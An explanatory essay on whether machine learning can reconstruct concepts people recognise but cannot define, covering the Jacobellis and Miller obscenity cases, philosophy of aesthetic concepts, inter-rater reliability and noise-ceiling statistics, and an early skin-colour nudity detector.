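# "I know it when I see it": whether machines can reconstruct concepts people cannot define

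## Concepts people recognise without being able to define them

A tacit concept is one that people apply with confidence but cannot define in a way that settles new cases. Beauty, obscenity and good writing are the usual examples. Most readers can tell a good paragraph from a bad one, but most could not give a rule that sorts paragraphs they have not yet read. A verdict is a single judgement that applies a concept, such as whether a film is obscene or how obscene it is.

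Programmers used to have to write down the conditions that defined a concept so that a machine could check them, which left tacit concepts out of reach. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples with people's verdicts on them, and a procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those verdicts. It is harder to tell whether the resulting program has copied the concept or only imitates the verdicts on familiar cases. The answer depends partly on what people are doing when they recognise something they cannot define, an ability whose best-known description, "I know it when I see it", comes from a judge.

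### A film in Cleveland Heights

On 13 November 1959 the Heights Art Theatre in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, began showing *The Lovers*, a French film by Louis Malle. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, a short history of the case, officers raided the theatre after a complaint, confiscated the film and arrested the manager, Nico Jacobellis. He gave up his right to a jury, and three judges convicted him on two counts of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film. They fined him $500 and $2,000, and he would go to the workhouse if he did not pay. Two higher Ohio courts upheld the conviction.

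In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), Justice William Brennan summarised the film as the story of a woman bored with her marriage who leaves her family for a young archaeologist. Ohio's objections were almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel. The film had played in about a hundred of the larger American cities, including Columbus and Toledo, and at least two nationally known critics had rated it among the best of its year.

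The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but the six disagreed about why. Brennan, joined by Arthur Goldberg, applied the test from *Roth v. United States* (1957), under which a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that its main theme appeals to "prurient interest". He concluded that the film was not obscene. Goldberg added that the love scene was so brief that only a censor's warning would make an audience notice it. Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, thought no conviction for showing a film could stand. Byron White agreed with the result without giving reasons. Among the dissenters, Chief Justice Earl Warren, joined by Tom Clark, would have deferred to the Ohio courts, and John Harlan, who had also watched the film, thought Ohio had acted within its limits in condemning it.

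In a one-paragraph opinion, Potter Stewart read the Court's decisions as limiting criminal obscenity law to "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the phrase further, adding that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". He then wrote the famous words "But I know it when I see it". People seldom quote the rest of that sentence, which gives his ruling: "the motion picture involved in this case is not that."

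Stewart was speaking of hard-core pornography, a narrower class than obscenity as Ohio understood it, and he used the phrase in saying that the film did not belong to that class. It is often easier to rule something out, because a judge can see that a film with one fleeting love scene is well outside a class without knowing where the boundary is.

Stewart's law clerk later described the conversation behind the phrase. The Comic Book Legal Defense Fund, an American free-speech organisation, reprints the account in *Obscenity Case Files* (2013). The clerk had been a Marine officer and Stewart a Navy officer. They compared material they had come across in the service and found that each had judged some of it pornographic "somewhat intuitively". They agreed that they knew it when they saw it and that further analysis was difficult, so the view Stewart gave as his own in the opinion was at first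 shared, though only by two former officers.

### Candour, and what it leaves out

Paul Gewirtz, a law professor at Yale, defended Stewart's remark in *On "I Know It When I See It"*, a 1996 article in the Yale Law Journal. He read it as candour about something judges do anyway, whereas critics tend to read it as a confession that Stewart had no reasons. Gewirtz argued that emotion and intuition have a proper place in judging, and that a judge who admits this is more honest than one who hides the reaction behind a formula. Harlan's dissent in the same case lends this some support. Harlan proposed a test, but he still wrote that everything depends in the end on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges".

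Stewart's candour did not help Jacobellis, the theatre manager, who had to decide whether to show the film in 1959, five years before Stewart gave his opinion. Stewart's judgement also cannot be checked. If a second judge watched the same film and recognised it as hard-core pornography, the two would have no way to settle their disagreement. Warren complained at the time that "hard core pornography" is no easier to define than "obscenity", so Stewart had only replaced one undefined term with another.

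For some years afterwards, the Court more or less decided obscenity cases by recognition. From 1967 it reversed convictions without a reasoned opinion whenever at least five justices, each applying a separate test, thought the material was not obscene. It decided at least 31 cases this way, according to Brennan's dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973). He thought the practice resolved the dispute between the parties but gave legislatures, other courts and booksellers almost no guidance. After sixteen years of attempts to define obscenity, he concluded that no available formula could reduce the vagueness to a tolerable level and still protect free speech. Echoing Stewart's phrase, he wrote that the justices had assumed they know obscenity when they see it but were "manifestly unable to describe it in advance", even though a criminal law has to give fair notice.

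Stewart joined that dissent. On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court's majority adopted a new three-part test for obscenity in *Miller v. California*. Stewart again sided with Brennan, who called the California statute overbroad and cited his own reasoning in *Paris Adult*. Stewart could still claim to recognise hard-core pornography, but he gave up the idea that such recognition could be the basis for a criminal law, at least where the audience consists of willing adults. In 1981 he said he somewhat regretted the phrase and expected to find it on his tombstone.

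Only part of this objection applies to a machine that returns verdicts without reasons. Anyone can run a fixed model on a film before showing it and get the answer it will give later, whereas nobody could consult Stewart in advance. Douglas proposed a roughly similar legal arrangement in his dissent from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1973 *Miller* decision, under which no prosecution would go ahead until a civil court had ruled on the particular book or film. Knowing the verdict in advance gives people notice, but it does not help them check the verdict, which may still be wrong.

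### Three claims in one phrase

People use "I know it when I see it" to make at least three claims: that nobody has found a definition, that no definition exists, and that people reach the verdict without conscious inference. Stewart said he had no definition, suggested that none might be possible when he wrote that the Court had been "trying to define what may be indefinable", and implied that he did not reason his way to the answer. The second claim implies the first, but failing to find a definition does not show that none exists, and neither claim settles how people reach the verdict.

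The standard example of a failed search for a definition comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein asks the reader to find something common to board games, card games, ball games and children's singing games. Patience involves no competition, and a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses, so neither competition nor winning and losing is common to all games. The reader instead finds overlapping similarities, which Wittgenstein called family resemblance because some members of a family share a nose and others a gait. People still use the word "game" without difficulty. However, the failure of some definitions does not prove that every definition will fail. The philosopher Bernard Suits later proposed that to play a game is to take on unnecessary obstacles voluntarily, which is at least a serious candidate.

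The claim that no definition exists needs a stronger argument, and the philosopher Frank Sibley gave one for aesthetic terms in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959). Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can tell that something is pale, curved, thin or symmetrical. Sibley holds that recognising something as "delicate", "graceful" or "garish" also takes an ability he calls taste. He argues that no set of the ordinary features is ever enough to guarantee the aesthetic one.

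His example is a vase that is pale pink, somewhat curving and lightly mottled. It may well be delicate, but it may also be insipid. Adding that it is slim and light does not settle the question, because the features typical of delicate things are almost exactly those typical of washed-out and anaemic ones. "Intelligent" has no tidy definition either, and the list of relevant abilities has no end. But skill at chess can count only in favour of intelligence, and nobody can sensibly deny that a person with enough such abilities is intelligent. Delicacy is different, because the same shade of pale blue that makes one picture delicate may spoil another.

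Sibley's claim goes well beyond family resemblance, since "intelligent" is as loose a concept as "game" and he still counts it among the concepts governed by conditions. His one exception is that ordinary features can rule an aesthetic term out. For example, a painting that consists entirely of pale bars on a fawn background cannot be garish. Stewart's verdict on *The Lovers* was also negative, and someone could perhaps have written a rule for it.

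Sibley also holds that aesthetic qualities depend on ordinary features such as shape and colour. Changing the curve of a vase, for example, may destroy its delicacy. If he is right, some function leads from those features to delicacy, even if no person could state it or argue from it. His thesis, if correct, rules out defining delicacy with a checklist of features, but it leaves open whether a machine could approximate the function with a large enough calculation fitted to enough examples.

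However, the function may need more inputs than the object itself. The philosopher Kendall Walton, whose argument appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009), imagines a society whose artists make "guernicas", works with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* that bulge from the wall like relief maps. People who saw Picasso's flat original as a guernica would find it cold or lifeless, while people who see it as a painting find it violent and dynamic. Warren had made a similar point about obscenity, that a scholarly treatise on pornography may offend nobody until somebody displays it to children. A model that receives only the pixels therefore lacks some of the information that the judgement depends on.

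People may be unable to define a concept they recognise even if a definition exists. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example that people can pick out an acquaintance's face among a thousand strangers but usually cannot say how. Faces have measurable geometry, so a full description may well exist even though the person who recognises the face has no access to it. Polanyi noted that the police can get some of this knowledge from a witness by offering a large collection of pictures of noses and mouths to choose from, so the witness does not have to describe the face.

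Eighteenth-century writers on taste had said much the same of beauty. Jean-Baptiste Dubos, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarked in 1719 that people judge a ragout by tasting it, not by working out the proportions of its ingredients. David Hume allowed that something more complicated, such as a poem, may take much reasoning to grasp, but he still considered the judgement that follows immediate. The judgements that Dubos, Hume and Polanyi describe may involve computation without involving conscious inference. For example, a brain may process a face extensively before the person is aware of recognising anybody.

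### Only unanalysed, or only prejudice

A sceptic might reply that many of these concepts can be defined but haven't been yet. People told acids from other liquids by their sour taste long before chemists could say what acids have in common, and the eventual definition showed that some of the old classifications were wrong. The same could be true of delicacy. The philosopher Helen Knight held that whether a face is "piquant" depends on criteria such as a turned-up nose and a pointed chin. *Aesthetic concepts* (Eaton, 1998) describes others who deny that aesthetic concepts differ in kind from the rest, and some who treat them as products of social custom, so that "harmony" may mean different things in different cultures or have no counterpart in some.

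Sibley rejected Knight's view and anticipated the reply that a finer vocabulary would help. He argued that even a name or a sample for every shade and curve would not be enough, because the same shade helps in one work and harms in another. His argument seems right about single features but less convincing about combinations. He says that each delicate thing is delicate through its own unique combination of features, and that generalising about these combinations is fruitless, but this looks at least partly like an empirical claim. Somebody could measure a few thousand vases, predict which of a new batch people will call delicate, and count the correct predictions. Success would show that the combinations have more in common than he supposed, though it would not produce a definition in his sense.

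Someone who confidently recognises a concept may nevertheless be perceiving nothing. Douglas wrote in *Miller* that what makes one person "boil up in rage" over a pamphlet may reflect only that person's neurosis. Similarly, an interviewer might claim to know a good candidate on sight but in fact respond to accent. His verdicts would feel to him as quick and certain as those of a good judge of candidates. Other people could expose the error by changing the accent while keeping the candidate's answers the same. A model that closely matches this interviewer's verdicts will have learned to respond to accent too, and its high score will look like success.

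### From examples to a score

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. To score a photograph of a vase, the computer first turns the photograph into numbers, such as the brightness of every dot in red, green and blue. These go to a first layer of simple units. In a common design each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. With inputs x₁, x₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, the unit's output is

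max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where b is one more adjustable number. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before it, and so on, until the last layer yields a single figure, say a score for delicacy.

The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. During training, the computer runs a vase through the network, compares the score with the one people gave, and works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would shrink the error. It adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then moves on to the next vase. After thousands or millions of these steps, the scores come close to people's. Nobody enters a rule about curves or pastel shades. In practice, engineers usually start a task like this with a network that has already gone through pretraining, which is general training on large amounts of images or text (a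 language model, for instance, learns to predict the next word). They then adapt it to the verdicts they care about.

The weights usually stay fixed once training ends, but the units' outputs, called activations, change with every input. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about something and that the network uses. For example, one group of units might output high numbers for curved vases and low numbers for angular ones. Those activations carry information about curvature, but if later layers don't use them, so that altering them leaves the score unchanged, they are a by-product rather than a representation.

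### Three levels of reconstruction

A reconstruction is a model's copy of a human concept, and it can succeed or fail at three levels.

*Same verdicts* means that the model's outputs match people's, on new cases as well as on the examples from training.

A model has *an internal state for the concept* if it represents the concept itself, rather than a set of separate cues that happen to accompany the concept in the training pictures. For delicacy, this state would be a pattern of activations that tracks delicacy in vases, drawings and melodies alike, and that the model's output depends on.

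*The same role* means that the state does in the model what recognising delicacy does in a person. Someone who finds a vase delicate may choose it over another, handle it more carefully, enjoy it, or change their mind when a critic points out a clumsy rim. A state that only feeds a score does none of this, even if it tracks delicacy accurately.

A machine can match people's verdicts without grasping the concept behind them. Sibley concedes that something close to a rule exists for glassware: other things being equal, the thinner the glass, the more delicate it is. A device could therefore measure the wall of a wine glass and print "delicate" whenever it is less than one millimetre thick. On a shelf of similar wine glasses, it might agree with human judges almost every time. But its only internal state is a thickness measurement. It would print "delicate" for a squat laboratory beaker with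 thin walls and not for a heavier vase with fine, pale ornament, and it could not assess a melody at all.

The same paper describes a human counterpart, a man who has no taste and wants to hide it. By shrewd observation he collects rules about what people call delicate, and he often says the right thing, but a slight change in the object can make his judgement wrong at any time. If someone told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invented an explanation, he would not detect the deception. Sibley adds that this man has no more reason of his own to choose tasteful objects than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

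Each level needs different evidence. Comparing a model's scores with people's ratings tests only whether their verdicts match. Finding an internal state requires examining the model's activations and changing them. Showing that the state plays the same role as recognition does in people also requires knowing what that role is, which is only partly understood. A shop that sells only wine glasses can sort them with the thickness gauge and needs none of this evidence.

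## Measuring how far people agree

A model can agree with people's verdicts only as far as people agree with one another. If half a group finds a vase delicate and the other half finds it insipid, any verdict the model gives will contradict someone. A weak correlation between a model's scores and human ratings may therefore come from a poor model of a clear concept or a very good model of a vague one. The model's builder cannot tell which without measuring how well the raters agree.

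### One against the rest, half against half

In this invented example, four people rate five vases for delicacy on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts each vase's average rating.

| | Vase 1 | Vase 2 | Vase 3 | Vase 4 | Vase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Dev | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
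| Model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of scores rise and fall together. It is not affected by some people giving higher marks to everything. The simplest measure of agreement correlates each person's ratings with the average of everybody else's. Ann's correlation with the other three is 0.41, Carla's 0.51, Ben's 0.79 and Dev's 0.83, and the average is 0.64. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) explain in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* that this average is how far any individual can be expected to agree with the rest of the group.

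Split-half reliability compares groups instead of individuals. Ann and Ben's average ratings of the five vases are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while Carla and Dev's are 4, 3, 2, 5 and 6. These two lists correlate at 0.60. But each half contains only two raters, and averages over two people are less stable than averages over four. The Spearman–Brown correction estimates the reliability R of the full group from the correlation r between the halves:

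R = 2r / (1 + r) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75.

The result depends on who ends up in which half. Pairing Ann with Carla gives an r of 0.75, and pairing Ann with Dev gives 0.53, so researchers average over many random splits. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 splits in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, a study of how people and vision models respond to images.

The same correction works for any number of raters. In the form that *SCRIBE* (2026) gives, the reliability of an average over n people is

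Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁),

where R₁ is the correlation to expect between two single raters. As long as R₁ is above zero, Rₙ climbs towards 1 as n grows, however little any two people agree. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, found that two women's ratings of abstract paintings correlated at only about 0.2. Yet the same ratings had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 (alpha is a common reliability figure, roughly the average of all the possible split-half results). With some 47 women in each group, the formula turns 0.2 into 0.92.

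A high alpha means only that a second group of the same size would produce much the same averages. Kramer and colleagues object that many studies of faces report it as if it showed that people agree.

### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how reliable the ratings are. The term is common in neuroscience, where *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses several ways of estimating it, but the same reasoning applies to ratings of vases. We can treat each rating as a value that all the raters share plus a deviation that belongs to one person. Averaging shrinks the deviations without removing them, so even a model that output the shared values exactly would not correlate perfectly with the average ratings. Its correlation would be √R, which in the example is √0.75, or about 0.87.

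The ceiling is higher than R because R compares two sets of averages that both contain leftover deviations, whereas a model's predictions need not contain any. A model can therefore match half of a sample better than the other half does. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a language model's predictions on differences of ideology correlated with half of the human respondents at 0.47, while the two halves correlated with each other at 0.35.

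The invented model's predictions correlate with the average ratings at 0.67. Squaring this gives 0.45, the share of the variance in the averages that the model explains. Since only a fraction R of that variance is open to explanation, the share of explainable variance explained is

r² / R = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), which predicts which problems a language model will learn to solve, uses this formula. Conwell and colleagues divide by R² instead, which would give the invented model a score of 0.80. Maier and colleagues describe the underlying confusion as common. People mistake reliability for the highest possible correlation, when it is the highest possible share of variance. This mistake makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are.

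How much this matters depends on R. Conwell and colleagues used two image sets. The beauty ratings for one, a collection of 900 everyday photographs called OASIS, have a reliability of 0.989, so the choice between dividing by R and dividing by R² makes almost no difference. The psychologist Edward Vessel and colleagues assembled the other from art, faces, landscapes and buildings, and its ratings have a reliability of 0.862. For that set, the average vision model's reported 61 per cent of explainable variance would fall to about 52 per cent.

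Calling the variation above the ceiling "noise" is also misleading, because when different people supply the ratings, it includes settled personal taste as well as carelessness. If Carla always prefers squat vases, her preference counts as noise in the average of the four. A model at the ceiling has captured everything the group shares, which may be a small part of what each member thinks.

The formulas also help with planning. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) examined ratings of how safe streets look and found a split-half correlation of 0.356, or 0.525 after correction, which puts the ceiling at about 0.72. The reliability of a single rating was 0.138, which implies roughly seven ratings per image. Collecting thirty per image would raise the ceiling to about 0.91, which no change to the model could do.

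### How much taste in beauty people share

People agree much more about the beauty of some things than of others. In the Vessel set, one person's ratings correlate with the average of the rest at 0.58 for landscapes but 0.28 for art, according to Conwell and colleagues. The difference seems to extend to film. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found that predictions of beauty transferred between viewers less well for *Loving Vincent*, an artistic film, than for *Home*.

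These correlations do not show whether someone who disagrees with the group has different taste or answered inconsistently, for example by clicking at random. To separate the two, researchers ask people to rate the same things twice. Disagreement that a person repeats is private taste, and the rest is error.

Leder and colleagues did this with 95 women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology students, who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. Among those who rated by their own taste, shared perceptions of differences between the artworks accounted for 16 per cent of the variance, and stable personal preferences for particular artworks accounted for 47 per cent. For faces the figures were 45 and 26 per cent. Private taste therefore made up about three-quarters of all taste in abstract art and a little over a third in faces. If each woman's tendency to give high or low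 ratings overall also counts as private taste, the share for faces rises to 44 per cent, close to the even split found in earlier work. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also found shared and private contributions of similar size for facial attractiveness.

People often disagree about the beauty of photographs of everyday things. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* (2019), Brielmann and Pelli had 757 Americans each rate a quarter of the OASIS photographs for beauty. Split-half reliability was 0.976, but two people's ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average. In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 photographs twice. Brielmann and Pelli concluded that 19 per cent of the variance in beauty ratings was shared taste, 58 per cent was private taste and 23 per cent was unrepeatable.

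The figure for shared taste is probably too low, because Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations before reading them as shares of variance. If a rating is a shared value plus a personal deviation, the correlation between two people is already the shared fraction. Leder and colleagues' data support this, since the artworks account for 16 per cent of the variance and the correlation between raters is about 0.2, not the 0.4 that squaring would imply. Without the squaring, about 40 per cent of the variance in OASIS is shared and a little under half is private. This fits better with Brielmann and Pelli's own regression, in which each photograph's average rating explained 36 per cent of the variance in individual ratings. Beauty in everyday photographs would then be about equally shared and private, much like beauty in faces.

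The size of the private part doesn't show what people disagree about. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to find out. People might all value the same qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each, or some might prefer what others dislike. For faces, differences in weight were enough to explain the disagreement. Among 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces, nobody's overall preferences ran against the group's.

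In art, by contrast, preferences among 553 people who rated paintings spread continuously from figurative to abstract, and 28 per cent of raters were on the opposite side from the group as a whole. For them, the average rating gets the direction of this preference wrong. However, the distribution had a single peak near the middle and a tail that extended past zero, so these raters did not form a separate group.

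The 28 per cent also depends on more than the paintings. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated 2,345 works from the same collection, far fewer had reversed preferences. On a stricter measure, the share of people whose preferences ran against the group's overall fell from 9.6 to 3.1 per cent. Higashi could not say whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale caused the difference. A published agreement figure therefore applies only to the objects and raters it was measured on, and a builder who changes either has to measure again.

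### Yes-or-no verdicts on offensive material

Verdicts on obscenity usually come as yes or no, and the plain percentage of agreement is then a poor guide. Suppose two moderators each reject 5 per cent of images, choosing at random. They will agree on about 90 per cent of the images without having any concept in common, because both let nearly everything through. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for such verdicts, corrects for this:

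kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the moderators actually agree on 95 per cent of images, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47. Each moderator then passes half the images the other rejects.

A dataset with one label per image does not allow even this calculation. In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system to moderate images that are "not safe for work", a broad category that includes violence and hate speech as well as pornography. They also found inconsistent or controversial labels in five popular test collections. They relabelled the doubtful images by hand and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom have confirmed the changes. Relabelling is a good way to correct mistakes, but when people disagree about an image, it only changes whose judgement the collection records. Several independent judgements per image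 would show which images were mislabelled and which ones people disagree about.

Two moderators who see the same things in an image can still reach opposite verdicts if they apply different rules. Bao and colleagues note that judgements of such images vary between regions, cultures and communities, partly because laws differ. A fair test of agreement therefore has to give both moderators the same rule.

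Jury verdicts are no better as a measure of agreement. If 70 per cent of a town would call a film obscene, twelve residents drawn at random would all start out with that view in only about one trial in 72. When such a jury returns a unanimous verdict, deliberation has probably produced much of the agreement.

A survey could measure the town's opinion directly, by asking either whether a film offends the respondent or whether it would offend other people. American obscenity law refers to "community standards", which sounds closer to the second question. The two questions can produce different answers. Leder and colleagues asked half of their participants to rate faces and abstract art by what people in general would like. For faces, these ratings correlated at 0.98 with the other group's own preferences. For abstract art, the correlation was 0.64, far below the maximum of about 0.92 that the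 reliability of the two sets of averages would allow. People therefore judged general taste accurately for faces, where taste was mostly shared, but much less accurately for abstract art, where it was mostly private. Researchers would need to test separately whether people can accurately judge what others find obscene.

### Whose judgement to copy

Most builders train their models to reproduce the average rating. The average is easy to obtain, stable once there are enough raters, and suited to decisions that one person makes for many, such as choosing a cover photograph. But it may match few people's own judgments, as with the paintings in Higashi's study.

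A model of the average can also look more typical than any individual person. Conwell and colleagues compared vision networks with individual people on the Vessel set. The networks' average correlation with the group's ratings was 0.67, higher than that of every respondent, and the typical respondent reached 0.46. Conwell and colleagues call the respondents' figure, with some caveats, a "ceiling of shared taste", but the networks exceed it by too much for the term to fit well.

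Much of this follows from arithmetic. A person's ratings reflect private taste and mistakes, which mostly cancel out in the average of other people's ratings. If each rating is a shared value plus an individual deviation, one person's expected correlation with the average of n others is √(R₁Rₙ), where R₁ is the correlation between two people and Rₙ is the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of n. If two people correlate at 0.2, one person's expected correlation with the average can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45, however many others are averaged. A model that scores 0.6 against the average of a very large group would easily beat the typical person but still leave 64 per cent of the shared variance unexplained. The average of any ten people from the same population would score higher, at about 0.85, even if none of the ten had unusual taste.

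Averaging explains only part of the advantage, because a model that had learned nothing about shared taste would score zero however smooth its predictions were. The advantage also shrinks where individuals already agree well. On the OASIS photographs, the networks were more typical than 74 per cent of respondents for beauty but only 17 per cent for pleasantness. The fair comparison uses two reference points: the one-against-the-rest correlation for a typical person, and √R for an ideal model. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) use both in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*.

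A model can predict what proportion of people will choose each score instead of predicting the average. An average of 4 out of 7 may mean that everybody was lukewarm or that half the raters loved a picture and half hated it, and a moderator would want to know which. Predicting these proportions requires many ratings for every item.

The spread may also contain less information than it seems to. In Brielmann and Pelli's data, ratings varied most for photographs with middling averages, partly because ratings near either end of the scale have little room to vary. They could roughly reproduce this pattern by taking each photograph's average, adding the same amount of random variation for every photograph, and rounding to the nearest score on the scale. A model that predicts spreads should at least be more accurate than this method.

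Copying a named group's judgments makes the result easier to interpret, because "obscene to adults in this county" is a more definite claim than "obscene". It is also the natural choice where different places have different rules. But people in a named group may not share the same taste. According to *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025), when countries agree little about a kind of material, such as melodies, people within a country generally agree little about it too.

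Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, art history students agreed with one another about the effects of artworks no more than psychology students did, though the psychology students knew far less about art. Higashi found that the preferences he inferred from people's ratings of paintings contained almost no information about the raters' age, sex or interest in art.

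Even so, two groups can agree closely overall and still differ greatly on the items that matter for a particular use. Men's and women's average beauty ratings of the OASIS photographs correlated at 0.94, but women rated 12 of the 14 photographs of nude couples more than a full point higher than men did. Someone building a decency filter would miss this difference if they checked only the overall correlation.

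The remaining option is to copy one person, which makes most sense where taste is largely private and the copy serves only that person. Higashi's method starts from what a whole population has in common and infers an individual's leanings from only 10 to 20 judgements. It then predicts that person's ratings of new images somewhat better than the population's average taste does.

Pham and Chikazoe (2026), in *Cross domain consistency of aesthetic preference-driven social behavior*, instead predicted how each of 37 people valued artworks from the valuations of the others, giving more weight to people with similar taste. The predictions correlated with the person's real valuations at 0.55, and at 0.35 when similarity of taste was measured only from rankings of faces. The method works only for artworks that other people have already valued.

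A person's consistency also limits how well a model can predict their ratings. In Leder and colleagues' study, the women's ratings of abstract art correlated at 0.71 with their own ratings a week later, so even a perfect model of one of them would correlate at only about 0.84 with a single set of her ratings. A model of one person raises privacy concerns as well. Higashi released his code but withheld the individual profiles because somebody could misuse them in hiring or surveillance.

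## Writing the concept down as rules

Once a builder has decided whose verdicts to copy, the easiest approach is to write the concept down as rules. If a page of criteria reproduced people's verdicts, nobody would have to collect thousands of ratings, and anyone could check the criteria by reading them. Courts have tried this with obscenity, and programmers with nudity. Rules that a machine could apply tended to pick out the wrong things, and the more accurate rules contained words that only someone who already had the concept could apply.

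### The Miller test

Marvin Miller sold "adult" books by post. Five of his advertising brochures arrived unrequested at a restaurant in Newport Beach, California, where the manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. A jury convicted him, and in *Miller v. California* (1973) the U.S. Supreme Court used his appeal to set out a new test. A work is obscene only if it meets all three conditions:

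1. An average person who applies the community's current standards would find that the work as a whole appeals to "prurient interest".
2. It shows or describes, "in a patently offensive way", sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
3. As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

A clerk could check some of this, such as whether a film shows sexual intercourse and whether the state's law lists it. Prurient interest is harder to judge. It is usually defined as a "shameful or morbid" interest in sex, nudity or excretion. In 1982, the state of Washington instead defined as prurient whatever "incites lasciviousness or lust", and a federal appeals court struck down the whole law because "lust" had come to include healthy desire. In *Brockett v. Spokane Arcades* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court thought that remedy too drastic but agreed that material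 arousing only normal sexual responses is not prurient. A juror therefore has to tell a morbid interest in sex from a healthy one, and the definitions don't explain how. The *Miller* majority had already thought it unrealistic to make jurors base their answer on "some abstract formulation".

The majority offered "a few plain examples" of what a state could prohibit as "patently offensive". Both examples begin with the words "Patently offensive representations or descriptions", so they rely on the term they are meant to illustrate. They also list acts, but one is "lewd exhibition of the genitals", and "lewd" is no easier to apply than "offensive".

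The U.S. Supreme Court considered how to judge "serious value" in *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), which arose from the criminal prosecution of two attendants at adult bookshops. The majority held that jurors should ask whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, regardless of what most of the community thinks. Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but doubted that reasonableness helps, since accomplished people have found literature in Dada and art in a copy of a soup can. He wrote that the reasonable man would have to be replaced by the "man of tolerably good taste". This is close to Sibley's view that applying aesthetic terms takes an ability beyond ordinary reason and eyesight.

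The test still constrains jurors. It specifies whose recognition counts, requires them to consider the whole work, and bars a conviction unless the work shows certain acts. This last requirement is a rule of exclusion, the one kind of rule that Sibley allowed for aesthetic terms. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) to reverse a jury's conviction of a cinema manager for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a film on many critics' lists of the year's ten best. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that even a unanimous jury could not convict someone over a picture of a woman's bare midriff. He noted that the camera stays off the actors' bodies during the film's sexual acts, that no genitals appear in those scenes, and that "nudity alone is not enough". Anyone can check these reasons by watching the film, but the justices had to watch it too, and Brennan remarked that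 the new test still left them deciding case by case.

Dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, Brennan objected more broadly that the meaning of such terms varies with the "experience, outlook, and even idiosyncrasies" of whoever defines them. The majority replied that the law does not need "god-like precision" and that different juries may reach different results about the same material. An earlier decision had tolerated some marginal cases, and Brennan answered that almost every case had turned out to be marginal. His experience may not be representative, because people seldom take an easy case to the Supreme Court. The justices would have seen mostly hard cases even if the test worked well in ordinary use.

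### A detector for naked people

A computer in the 1990s could not interpret "patently offensive", so programmers substituted something it could measure. *Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) describes a program that looks for large areas of skin colour and then for limbs within them.

The first stage relies on the fact that skin gets its colour from blood, which is red, and melanin, which is yellow and brown. Skin therefore has a narrow range of hues, its colour becomes more saturated as it becomes yellower, and it has little texture. Fleck and Forsyth, in *Naked People Skin Filter*, give the exact thresholds. The program takes the red, green and blue values of each pixel, R, G and B, and converts them with L(x) = 105 log₁₀(x + 1), leaving aside a little random noise that it adds. It then computes

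Rg = L(R) − L(G)

By = L(B) − (L(G) + L(R)) / 2.

Brighter light multiplies all three colour values by about the same factor, which the logarithms turn into a constant that cancels out. The program treats By and Rg as coordinates on a plane, taking the direction of the point as the hue and its distance from the centre as the saturation. After some smoothing, it marks a pixel as skin if the local texture is at most 5 and either the hue is between 110 and 150 degrees with a saturation of 20 to 60, or the hue is between 130 and 170 degrees with a saturation of 30 to 130.

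For example, a pixel with red 200, green 150 and blue 120 has an Rg of 13 and a By of −17, which gives a hue of 142 and a saturation of 21. This pixel passes, and so would a pixel from a picture of pine board or piecrust with the same three color values.

The program then enlarges the marked regions to include highlights, which are often too white to be marked. If the enlarged regions cover at least 30 per cent of the picture, the program goes on to the second stage. Fleck and Forsyth call the use of two overlapping ranges a "historical accident" and recommend a different shape to anyone starting again.

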